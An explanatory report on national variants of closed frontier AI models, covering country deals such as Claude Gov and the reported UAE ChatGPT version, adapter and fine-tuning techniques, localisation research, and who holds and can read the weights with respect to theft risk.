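# National variants of closed frontier AI models: who holds the weights, what fine-tuning reveals, and how many copies need protecting

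## What governments ask for and what developers have supplied

A national variant is a version of a closed AI model that its developer has adapted for one country's language, law, culture or government. Demand comes from governments that want frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but cannot build them at home. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", by which they mean more than a translated American product.

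National variants of closed models raise two security worries. A customer allowed to fine-tune a closed model might learn enough to reconstruct the underlying model, and each national version might give thieves another model to steal. Both worries depend on what the developer hands over when it adapts a model, and little about that is public. Some details come from company and government announcements, and others from journalists citing anonymous sources. Almost nobody has disclosed where the weights are stored, which is the detail that matters most for theft.

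### Weights, fine-tuning and theft

A language model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings, its weights. The function takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far};\ \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the full list of weights. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training is the search for a good $\theta$. A computer measures how badly the model predicted real text, or how poorly its answers scored. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts every weight slightly in its direction, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. $\theta$ holds most of the value of the developer's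 spending on chips, data and research. Anyone with $\theta$, a description of how the weights fit together and enough hardware can run the model.

A model is closed when its developer sells access to it but does not publish its weights. Customers send text to machines that hold the weights and receive only an answer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work this way.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, say a few thousand corrected answers in a local dialect. It starts from the weights of the developer's general model and ends somewhere nearby:

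$$\theta_{\text{national}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

Here, "base model" means the general model before any national tuning, even if it is already a finished assistant. Many researchers use the term only for the raw text predictor that exists before a company trains it to answer questions. The developer can store the change $\Delta$ in a small separate file, called an adapter, or add it into a complete new set of weights, and much of the security question depends on which. Some adaptations have no $\Delta$. A written instruction before each question, or a library of national documents for the model to consult, changes the answers without changing any weights.

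The theft of model weights is especially serious because it can go unnoticed and is hard to remedy. Weights are stored as files, and a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. (Developers of closed models rarely publish the real sizes.) Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. A company can reset a stolen password or close an abusive customer's account because both work only through its own machines, but a stolen model runs on the thief's machines without contacting the developer. The developer can't patch it or monitor what it is asked, and the thief can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals the developer trained in. Expensive hardware limits who can run a very large model, and newer models make an old one less valuable, but the developer still can't recall the stolen copy.

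### Iceland and Japan: language only

Early localisation work dealt with grammar and vocabulary and involved little politics. In March 2023, at the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI announced that it had worked with the government of Iceland and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, to improve the model's Icelandic. Fewer than 400,000 people speak the language, and the government worried that it would lose ground to English as more of daily life moved on to computers. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. For GPT-4, some 40 volunteers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge and correct a model's answers and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer.

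That feedback went into GPT-4 itself. OpenAI announced no separate Icelandic model, so Iceland got localisation without a national variant. This route deserves more attention in discussions of sovereign AI, because a country that mainly wants its language handled well may not need its own weights.

OpenAI made a separate model for Japan. When it opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, it announced a custom version of GPT-4 for Japanese, which it said was better at translating and summarising Japanese text and up to three times faster than its predecessor. Local businesses had early access. The model was made for the Japanese-language market rather than for a state, and OpenAI did not announce where it kept the custom weights.

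### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) turned such one-off projects into a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It offered to help partner countries build domestic data centres, to provide their citizens with a ChatGPT customised for local language and culture, and to raise a national start-up fund with them. Partners would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

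OpenAI did not say how far the customisation would go. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* identified this as one of the big questions at the launch, since it affects whether a country buys American or Chinese AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that no single template would fit every deal, that some places might want a model for one specific purpose, and that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms. Nobody asked him in print what would happen when a customer's wishes conflicted with those freedoms.

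A deal under this programme need not produce a national variant. The partnership with the British government that OpenAI (2025) announced in July 2025 was presented as a memorandum about economic growth and the use of AI. OpenAI for Chile, launched in November 2026, has the stated aims of supporting AI adoption in public administration, building civil servants' skills and helping local start-ups. These aims do not include a Chilean ChatGPT. The agreement is non-binding and sets no investment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, and the details are still to come. Counting the countries listed on OpenAI's website would therefore overestimate the number of national variants.

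### Claude Gov

The clearest case of a finished national variant was made for the developer's own government. In June 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models exclusively for US national security customers. Agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and only people who work in classified environments have access.

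Anthropic said the Claude Gov models refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security work, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. The company gave no figures for these improvements and did not explain how it achieved them. It said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

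The first change on that list is to what the model is willing to do. A general-purpose model that resists working with documents with secrecy markings makes sense for the public, but it is little use to an analyst who works only with such documents. Anthropic changed which requests the model refuses because a government needed it to, so the best-documented national variant already differs from the general model in more than language and subject knowledge. The change need not be sinister, but it shows that American developers already adjust refusals for states. The argument over foreign variants is therefore about which adjustments developers should make and for which states.

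Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate in top secret environments. The US government keeps such networks separate from the public internet, so the weights are almost certainly stored on machines inside them. Anthropic has not announced whose machines those are or how many copies of the weights they hold.

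Hosting a model for a government is different from tuning one, though the product names obscure the difference. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of global public sector, announced in September 2026 that the general model Fable 5.1 had reached the company's Claude for Government platform. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026), she added that Mythos and Opus, two more Claude models, would become available "on the high side", which generally means on classified systems. She did not describe any of the three as specially trained for government use. If they are the ordinary models running on government machines, they add more copies of existing weights that a thief could steal, but no national variant.

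### Estonia, and the rules for localisation

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a post that set out what a country may and may not change and described a pilot in Estonia. The company was testing a localised ChatGPT for students there as part of ChatGPT Edu, its education product, and was incorporating the local curriculum and teaching approaches. OpenAI did not explain in the post how it was doing this. A developer can add a curriculum by fine-tuning the model, giving it instructions or connecting it to a document library. Only fine-tuning produces new weights, so the Estonian pilot may or may not involve them. OpenAI also said it was exploring pilots with other countries, which it did not name.

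The rules are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. They have two layers, which differ in scope.

OpenAI's red lines apply to every deployment, including government partnerships. The company will not allow its models to enable severe harms, including violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance. It also will not allow them to be used for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life. It commits to protecting people's privacy.

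OpenAI has also made promises about the products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A localised version may differ in language and tone, but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces OpenAI to omit information, each affected answer will include a notice explaining what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the missing content. OpenAI will also label additions.

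On paper, this standard is fairly demanding. A ministry could have ChatGPT use its dialect and forms of address, and could have content removed where the law requires it, provided that the user is told. It could not have a version that omits one side of a dispute without telling the user.

### The version for the UAE government

On the day those rules appeared, Semafor reported on a project that could conflict with them. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, wrote that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a ChatGPT tuned for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for use by the country's government. People familiar with the matter said that the tuning would cover local language, political outlook and speech restrictions, but that details were still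 under discussion. The most striking claim, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, comes from a single unnamed person who worked on the project.

Albergotti reports that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets, because that would be prohibitively expensive. Instead it uses post-training, which covers everything done to a model after the long initial run on huge amounts of text, including fine-tuning. A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI explained that small adjustments can bring out a dialect if samples of it were in that initial text. Albergotti writes that OpenAI "adds new layers to the model", which might mean literal extra components or might loosely describe ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear from the phrase what kind of file the work produces.

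The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE alongside the government version. OpenAI planned to tailor answers where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction had applied, which matches the published promise about labels.

The government version is harder to reconcile with the rules. They plainly allow dialect, and they allow speech restrictions in a consumer product if OpenAI labels the gaps. They forbid changes of substance and balance, which include a royal political line if it affects which facts appear and how much weight they get. But this ban applies to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. Officials are arguably not consumers, and a system that OpenAI builds with G42 is arguably not a direct offering. On a narrow reading, then, the promise that most clearly rules out a royal political line doesn't cover the government version,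 where someone reportedly wants one.

A wider reading is also possible, because OpenAI writes that the Model Spec's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models, and the objective point of view is one of the Spec's principles. The company has not explained which reading governs a version for government use. The red lines apply on either reading, and the ban on large-scale manipulation could cover a chatbot that steered a population's political views. OpenAI would be judging its own customer if it decided whether the ban also covers a chatbot that gives civil servants the official position.

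Slant that comes from fine-tuning is also hard to label. Software can attach a notice when a filter blocks an answer, because the block is a distinct event. But if training has changed how a model talks about the ruling family, the change is spread across the weights and appears as slightly different wording in a great many answers, so there is no distinct event to attach a notice to. OpenAI could put a general warning on the whole product, but it has promised consumers a notice in each affected response, and nobody has published a way to do that for slant from fine-tuning.

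OpenAI's financial ties to the Gulf give outsiders a reason to want the answer in writing. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought into OpenAI in October 2025, as Albergotti notes. In November 2026 OpenAI was pursuing another very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). The party asking for the variant therefore overlaps with parties whose capital OpenAI wants, though none of this is evidence that OpenAI has bent a rule.

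### What had arrived by the end of 2026

Nobody appears to have announced delivery of the tuned government version. The best opportunity to do so was on 2 November 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Abu Dhabi and the crown prince watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, describes all four, and none is for a tuned ChatGPT.

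The agreement closest to it concerns what Abu Dhabi calls Machine-Readable Government. The project translates a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use to help officials check permit and certificate applications. Each assessment links to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. A first pilot, on food imports, is already in use. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) rightly contrasts that single pilot with the emirate's talk of becoming the first fully AI-native government. Nothing in the description requires fine-tuning. A system that must cite the rule behind each finding would more naturally look up the rules than store them in its weights, though neither side has published the design.

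The agreement with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, is similarly unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reports that the partners will combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data, on computing infrastructure that G42 provides inside the UAE. "Combine" could mean training the models on the data or only giving them access to it. The first application is planning oil and gas fields. The companies have not disclosed the price or a rollout date.

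The other two agreements are broader. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use AI to analyse investments. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools, and to build AI products with OpenAI for large Emirati organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). That agreement could include a tuned government chatbot, but no one has said that it does.

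A senior Abu Dhabi official interviewed for *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) dated the partnership to early 2026. Semafor's story ran at about that time, which makes a connection between the two projects plausible but is far from enough to establish one. The version that Albergotti described may still be in development, may have been scaled back into the announced projects, or may be in use without an announcement. Governments don't usually announce their internal tools, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it isn't in use.

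The location of the variant's weights is undisclosed, but OpenAI has published some information about its general models in the UAE. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for business and education customers, distinguishes two services. Data residency keeps a customer's stored content in a chosen region. Inference residency also keeps the processing of that content by the model, on graphics processors (GPUs), in the region. OpenAI offers inference residency only in the UAE, the United States and Europe. In late August 2026, GPT-5.2 was the only model that OpenAI ran in the UAE; by late November, the GPT-5.6 family was available there.

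A processor must load a model's weights to run it, so copies of GPT-5.6 must be present in Emirati data centres, at least in working memory while the model answers questions. The help page covers customers' content, but not where the weights are stored between sessions, whether OpenAI encrypts them, or who else could read them. Its list of models for the UAE includes no Emirati version. If the government variant exists and officials use it through this same service, its weights are in the country too, but they need not be if OpenAI serves it from elsewhere.

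## Which forms of localisation create new weights

Whether a localised model has its own weights depends on how the developer made it. OpenAI says it wants localised systems that still benefit from a global, frontier-level model, and almost every method in the table below fits that description. The table orders the methods by what each one produces. The sizes are for a hypothetical base model with a trillion weights at one byte each, or one terabyte (TB) in total.

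| Method | What the developer ends up with | Size | Runs without the base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A text file | Kilobytes | No |
| Document retrieval | A library and a search index | Depends on the library | No |
| Adapter | A small file of added weights | About 4 GB in the example below | No |
| Merged variant | A complete set of weights, with the adapter added in | 1 TB | Yes |
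| Full fine-tuning | A complete set of retrained weights | 1 TB | Yes |
| Continued pretraining on national text | An adapter or a complete set | A few GB to 1 TB | Only if complete |
| Distillation into a smaller model | A complete set for the smaller model | The developer's choice | Yes |
| National data in the next global model | No separate file | None | Does not arise |

### Instructions and retrieval

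The simplest way to localise a model is to put text in front of every question. The text might include instructions to answer in Estonian, use the formal form of address and follow the national curriculum. It can also include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The model processes all of this as input, and the weights $\theta$ stay the same.

Retrieval automatically selects text to add to the model's prompt. Software splits a library of national documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and inserts them into the prompt before the model answers. If parliament amends a law, someone replaces a document and the next answer can reflect the change.

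Both methods take up space in the model's input and add computation to every question. They also depend on how well the model can use what it reads, which is a problem for languages it barely handles. A thief who copied the instructions and the library would get documents that might be sensitive, but would not get the model.

### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix $W$ turns one list of numbers, $x$, into another, $Wx$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, leaves $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

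$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The small number $r$ is the rank. The adapted model computes

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

Here $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands the result to full length. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which one can fold into $B$.) Training starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapted model initially matches the base exactly and then diverges from it.

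Take a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, which holds 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold $8{,}192 \times 16$ numbers each, or 262,144 together:

$$\frac{r(d+k)}{dk} = \frac{262{,}144}{67{,}108{,}864} \approx 0.39\%$$

But the change to this layer's output can combine only 16 independent directions out of 8,192. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model needs few directions. A rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, which didn't include learning a new language.

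If all the weights of a trillion-weight model sit in matrices of this size and the developer adapts every matrix, the adapter has about 3.9 billion numbers and takes up 3.9 GB at one byte each. Real adapters vary a lot in size. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which produced a 35 MB file for a 350 GB model. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical adapter at around 1 per cent of the model's size. At those two ratios, an adapter for a trillion-weight model would take up between 100 MB and 10 GB.

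LoRA has become the usual kind of adapter, but an older kind inserts extra layers between the existing ones. These layers must run one after another, which made a small GPT-2 model up to about 30 per cent slower in Hu and colleagues' tests. If the "new layers" Albergotti reports are either kind of adapter, the UAE version involves new weights and not just instructions.

### Complete sets of weights

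A developer that has trained an adapter can compute $W + BA$ once for every adapted matrix and save the results. This is merging. The merged file is as large as the base and runs at the base's speed without needing the base. Merging requires no training, only addition, so anyone with both the base and an adapter can make a merged variant. It is also reversible: someone with the merged variant and its adapter can subtract $BA$ and get the base back. (Several merged variants together can give the base away even without the adapters, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed for smaller models.)

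Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The change $\Delta$ has as many numbers as the model itself and generally cannot be written as the product of two thin matrices. The difference in storage between full fine-tuning and LoRA grows with the number of customers. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3 would need 354 GB, including the shared base, against 35 TB for a hundred fully tuned models.

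Continued pretraining is harder to classify because it can change all the weights or train only an adapter. The developer resumes training the model to predict the next token, this time on a large body of national text such as newspapers, archives or court rulings. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small Tajik-language model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens in total, over three passes through a Tajik corpus. This took 47 hours on three H100 GPUs. The developers trained only an adapter, then merged it into the base model. An announcement that a company has "trained the model on the national archive" would therefore not show whether a new complete set of weights exists.

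Distillation starts a different model altogether. The developer has the large model answer a great many questions, in the national language for instance, and trains a smaller model on the answers. The result has its own weights, usually in matrices of different shapes, and needs much less hardware. That would suit a ministry that wants to run a model in its own building. (Outsiders can also distil a closed model without permission, by collecting its answers through the ordinary service.)

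### One base, many adapters

Adapters let many customers share one copy of the base. When questions from several countries arrive together, the machine does the compute-heavy multiplication by $W$ for all of them in one batch. It then adds each country's own $B(Ax)$, which takes little compute. Storing $N$ variants takes one base plus $N$ adapters, whereas merging would need $N$ complete models, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out. In the trillion-weight example, two hundred national adapters of 3.9 GB total about 0.8 TB, less than the base, while two hundred merged variants would take up 200 TB.

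This works in practice, at least on small models. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) served a 7-billion-weight Llama model from a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The system handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with two thousand. When they ran separate merged copies on the same GPU instead, five copies handled 2.04 requests a second, and a hundred did not fit in memory.

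The delay from serving many adapters depends mainly on how many are active at the same moment and how much memory they occupy. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a batch at 256 requests and raised the number of different adapters in it from 8 to 128. The time per token on Mistral-7B rose from 36 to 80 milliseconds. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports that, on the same model with all the adapters in GPU memory, throughput fell from 78 to 46 requests a second between 128 and 256 adapters. These results are compatible with the earlier ones from Sheng and colleagues, who kept their two thousand adapters in ordinary memory and loaded only those the current batch needed. Some of the slowdown also comes from software that reserves more GPU work per adapter than the adapter uses. Li and colleagues fixed that and cut the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28 per cent.

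None of this would stop a developer from serving every country from shared bases, but a developer might still prefer to merge some adapters into the base. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of traffic at an unnamed company that used over a thousand adapters. Five of them received more than 70 per cent of the requests for one popular model, and the researchers considered this enough to justify merging those five into the base on dedicated servers. A variant that a whole civil service used all day might well get enough traffic to justify the same treatment. Large adapters also slow down small ones in the same batch. Putting a rank-8 adapter next to a rank-128 one made the slowest rank-8 answers start 84 per cent later, which gives the developer a reason to move a big national adapter to its own machines.

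Sharing a base copy also requires the countries to use the same machines. Jaiswal and colleagues found that rules on where customer data may go already tied adapters to particular regions. A government that insists on its own data centre, or on a network cut off from the internet, needs a base copy there, however small its adapter is.

### Leaving no variant

A developer can instead add a country's texts, corrections and test questions to the training of its next global model, as OpenAI did with Icelandic feedback for GPT-4. When that model replaces the old one everywhere, the country gets its improvement without separate weights. But the country has to wait for the new release and gives up control, and its data ends up in weights used worldwide, which a ministry may not want. One set of weights can handle Icelandic and Arabic equally well, but it can't apply different countries' default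 refusals to different users unless something outside the weights, such as an instruction, specifies which to use.

For language, this option keeps improving without any national project. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares models by release date, average translation scores for languages with little training text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, compared with about 0.85 for widely used languages. The best recent models reach roughly 0.74. Frontier models also seem to contain a good deal of local knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), four closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no national tuning, answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English.

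Models do very poorly in some languages, which average scores don't show. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through a sequence of languages and back. On the African and South American sequences, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model 43.7, though the strongest models did well on sequences of more widely used languages. Newer models may do better, given the trend in M-GATE. For now, a country whose language is in the African or South American sequences has reason to ask for more than the global model.

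### How much tuning a language needs

Nearly all the published experiments use small open models, because outside researchers can't freely modify the weights of closed ones. These experiments are a better guide to which factors matter than to how much tuning a frontier model would need.

Individual experiments seem to disagree on whether prompting a model or changing its weights works better for adapting it to a language. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) compared methods across five languages, three models and seven tasks. Few-shot prompting and translating the question into English first both heavily outperformed the methods that changed weights. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) found the reverse for Bashkir, a Turkic language of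 Russia. When models sorted articles into news and analysis, the best prompt scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best adapter scored 0.75.

The results probably differ because the two teams trained for different things. Arabov and Khaybullina trained their adapters on thousands of labelled examples of the same task they tested. Toukmaji and Flanigan wanted a model that was better in the language generally, so that users could prompt it for anything. A national assistant is closer to the second case. The Bashkir adapters are better evidence about narrow government tools, such as one that routes letters to the right office.

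How much of the language the base model has already learned also matters. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) tested 20 languages on three small models. For languages in Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic script, light tuning raised accuracy at sorting texts by topic to more than 0.6 on average. For some languages in rare scripts, it did almost nothing. Accuracy for Santali, an Indian language with its own alphabet, stayed slightly below the score from always guessing the most common topic. The software that splits text into tokens had broken nearly every Santali character into raw bytes, leaving the model almost no meaningful units to learn from.

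Prompting worked better than fine-tuning where accuracy started below 0.3. Showing the model one similar sentence with its English translation raised accuracy by more than 0.22 on average. Where the model already had some grasp of the language, this added less than 0.07, and fine-tuning worked better.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) traces how this changes as a model learns. It took snapshots of a 1-billion-weight model during its original training and tried to get each one to answer in 42 writing systems. After 1 billion tokens of training, two examples in the prompt worked for none of the 42, while a rank-8 LoRA worked for 38 or 39. After 21 billion tokens the prompt worked for 26, and in the finished model both methods worked for nearly all of them. A LoRA can add some of what the base model is missing, while a prompt can only bring out an ability the model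 has already formed. The failed tuning on rare scripts is compatible with this, because Li, Zhao and Scarton used a lighter method than LoRA, one that only rescales signals already inside the model, and because sorting texts by topic requires understanding them, which is harder than writing in the right script.

Frontier models were trained on far more text than any of these, so a prompt or a small adapter should achieve much of the localisation for most national languages. This fits what a person at OpenAI told Albergotti about bringing out dialects already in the training data.

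Languages that the base model barely covers need larger changes to its weights. *Soro* (2026), which presents two Tajik models with 12 and 27 billion weights, used ranks of 128 and 64 for continued pretraining, on the grounds that a model must change more to learn a language than to learn a new manner. At rank 128, the adapter in the trillion-weight example would grow from 3.9 GB to about 31 GB. *LLiMba* (2026), on Sardinian, confirms an earlier finding that LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the new material differs greatly from the original training data, although LoRA does less harm to the model's other abilities. The countries with the strongest case for a variant are therefore also the most likely to need a complete new set of weights.

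Training on national text can also make a model worse. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues trained a small open Google model on 10 billion tokens, three-quarters of them Armenian news. Its Armenian became more fluent, but its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 62 to 41 per cent, even though a fifth of the training text was English, the standard protection against such forgetting. Smaller training steps brought the score back to 55 per cent. When the team also replaced 6 per cent of the mix with translated mathematics and science problems, the score rose to 72 per cent, and the model's average over six tests ended 2.2 points above the base model's. A ministry that offers its newspaper archive is therefore supplying only part of the data needed. In the Bashkir experiments, continued pretraining also made one of three models worse at predicting Bashkir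 text, though it improved the other two.

### National law

Retrieval alone may not be enough for legal work, even though law seems suited to it because statutes are public, exact and often amended. The strongest evidence comes from Germany. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 public-law cases in the style of the state examination. Without documents, the models scored between 5 and 76 out of 100. Giving seven of them a search system added at most 4.1 points and made no significant difference for three. Poor search does not fully explain the small gains, because scores rose by only 2 to 6 points when the team skipped the search and supplied nearly all the statutes that the reference solution cites. Retrieval is still the fallback where there is too little material for training, which is why *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework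 for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) relies on it.

Models that were better at reciting statutes from memory also scored higher on the essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the 32 models. This doesn't show that a country has to get its law into the weights, and Zubaer and colleagues don't claim it does. A larger and better-trained model will probably both remember more statutes and argue better. They also didn't tune any model on German law, so nobody knows how many points that would have added. The safer conclusion is that much of the skill lies in spotting the issues and applying the rules, which a library doesn't supply.

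One option is to train a model to look up the law, as a Chinese experiment did. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained to search a store of statutes, taking dates into account. It averaged 55.9 over seven legal tasks, against 50.6 for the much larger general model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 48.7 for the best law-tuned model tested. Its lead was largest at quoting the right article, where it scored 96.7 against DeepSeek's 63.3. The training created new weights, but the text of the law stayed in the store, where an official can update it. A model with the statutes in its weights would need retraining after each reform.

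### Cultural norms

Very little tuning is needed to change the values a model expresses, but directing the change towards particular values is hard. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three open models' answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each model answered as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. No model matched respondents from its home country best, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents.

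They then trained LoRA adapters on the five groups that each model represented worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one GPU. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, the mismatch fell by 16.8 per cent and all five groups improved. But the adapter moved much of the error on to people it wasn't meant to affect, and the worst-represented groups changed completely, from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

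An instruction can partly localise a model without creating new weights. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which telling later GPT models which nationality to answer as brought their answers closer to survey responses for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, though a Western default remained. A government that wanted a particular political tone could probably get it with either an instruction or an adapter. The adapter would be much harder for outsiders to inspect, because an instruction is text that an auditor can read.

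### Hard cases for the definitions

A thief who copies only a national adapter can't run it and doesn't have a full copy of the model, because the file holds changes to matrices the thief doesn't have. Attaching it to an open model won't help, because the matrices will rarely have the right shapes, and even if they did, the adapter was trained to fit a different model. The adapter still deserves protection, because if the base model ever leaks, the thief can add the adapter to it in a few minutes and have a working national variant.

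A machine with one base model and fifty adapters holds one full copy of the weights, even though it can run fifty-one models. This remains true if the software adds an adapter to the base in memory and subtracts it afterwards, as Hu and colleagues proposed for switching between tasks. Saving the merged models to disk as separate files creates more full copies.

Developers also compress models by storing each weight at lower precision. At half a byte per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 GB, and most of its weights no longer exactly match the original's. It is still a full copy, because it runs without the original and behaves much like it. A model compressed far enough performs like a much smaller one, and calling it a copy of the frontier model would then be misleading, but there is no agreed threshold for this.

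A distilled national model passes the test of running alone, but it is neither the base model nor a merged variant. It counts as a full copy of itself and not of its teacher, so a country that hosts only the distilled model doesn't add a place where a thief could find the frontier weights. A thief who stole it would still gain whatever abilities the smaller model had acquired. The answer changes if the developer built the small model by cutting layers out of the large one and then training it on the large model's answers, because some of the stolen weights would then come from the teacher. A buyer can't tell from the word "distilled" which method the developer used.

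## Who owns, stores and can read a national variant

Once a developer has made new weights for a country, someone has to keep the file. A minister who announces that the country has "its own model" leaves open who that is, because having a model covers at least five powers, and each can belong to a different party:

- owning the weights, meaning the legal rights in them, which usually come from a contract
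- storing them, which makes a party their custodian
- reading them, meaning access to the unencrypted numbers
- running the model, meaning getting answers from it
- altering or deleting the weights

The ability to read the weights matters most for theft, because anyone who has it can make a usable copy. A custodian that holds only an encrypted file can't make one, but it can always destroy the file. An owner with no other power has only a claim to bring in court. Running the model requires the least access. A civil servant can do it by typing questions into a chat window, without owning, storing or reading the weights.

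The first column of powers in the table covers what each party is allowed to do under contract, which does not constrain a thief. The other columns cover what each party can do in practice, which depends on how the machines are designed.

| Arrangement | Owns | Stores | Can read | Can run | Can alter or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning in the developer's own service | Developer owns the base; the contract decides the rest | Developer or its cloud supplier | Developer | Customer, while the developer keeps serving it | Developer; customer can delete |
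| Tuning in a large commercial cloud | Developer owns the base; the contract decides the rest | Cloud company | Cloud company's machines, while the model runs | Customer, while the cloud company keeps serving it | Cloud company; customer can delete |
| Stargate UAE | Undisclosed | Probably OpenAI and Oracle, in G42's buildings | Undisclosed; probably OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; probably OpenAI |
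| Sealed system on the customer's premises | Google | Customer or a hosting company | Nobody, if the seal holds | Customer, while the machine passes its checks | Google can replace the model; customer can erase it |
| Weights under licence | Developer owns the base; the contract decides the rest | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### Tuning inside the developer's own service

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps almost everything. A ministry uploads pairs of questions and good answers, and the developer trains the model on them. The ministry then gets a model name to put in its requests, but never a file containing the weights.

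OpenAI promises business customers that their tuned models are "for your use alone", according to a copy of its privacy page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI also promises not to serve a tuned model to other customers or use it to train other models, and it keeps the training data until the customer deletes the files. These promises give the customer exclusive use of the model, but they don't make the customer the owner of the weights. They also don't stop OpenAI from reading the weights, since its machines have to load them to answer a question.

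Even here, the developer may not be the only company that holds the weights. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", as quoted by VentureBeat. OpenAI has since taken on other data-centre partners, including Oracle, so more companies probably hold its weights now.

### Tuning in a large commercial cloud

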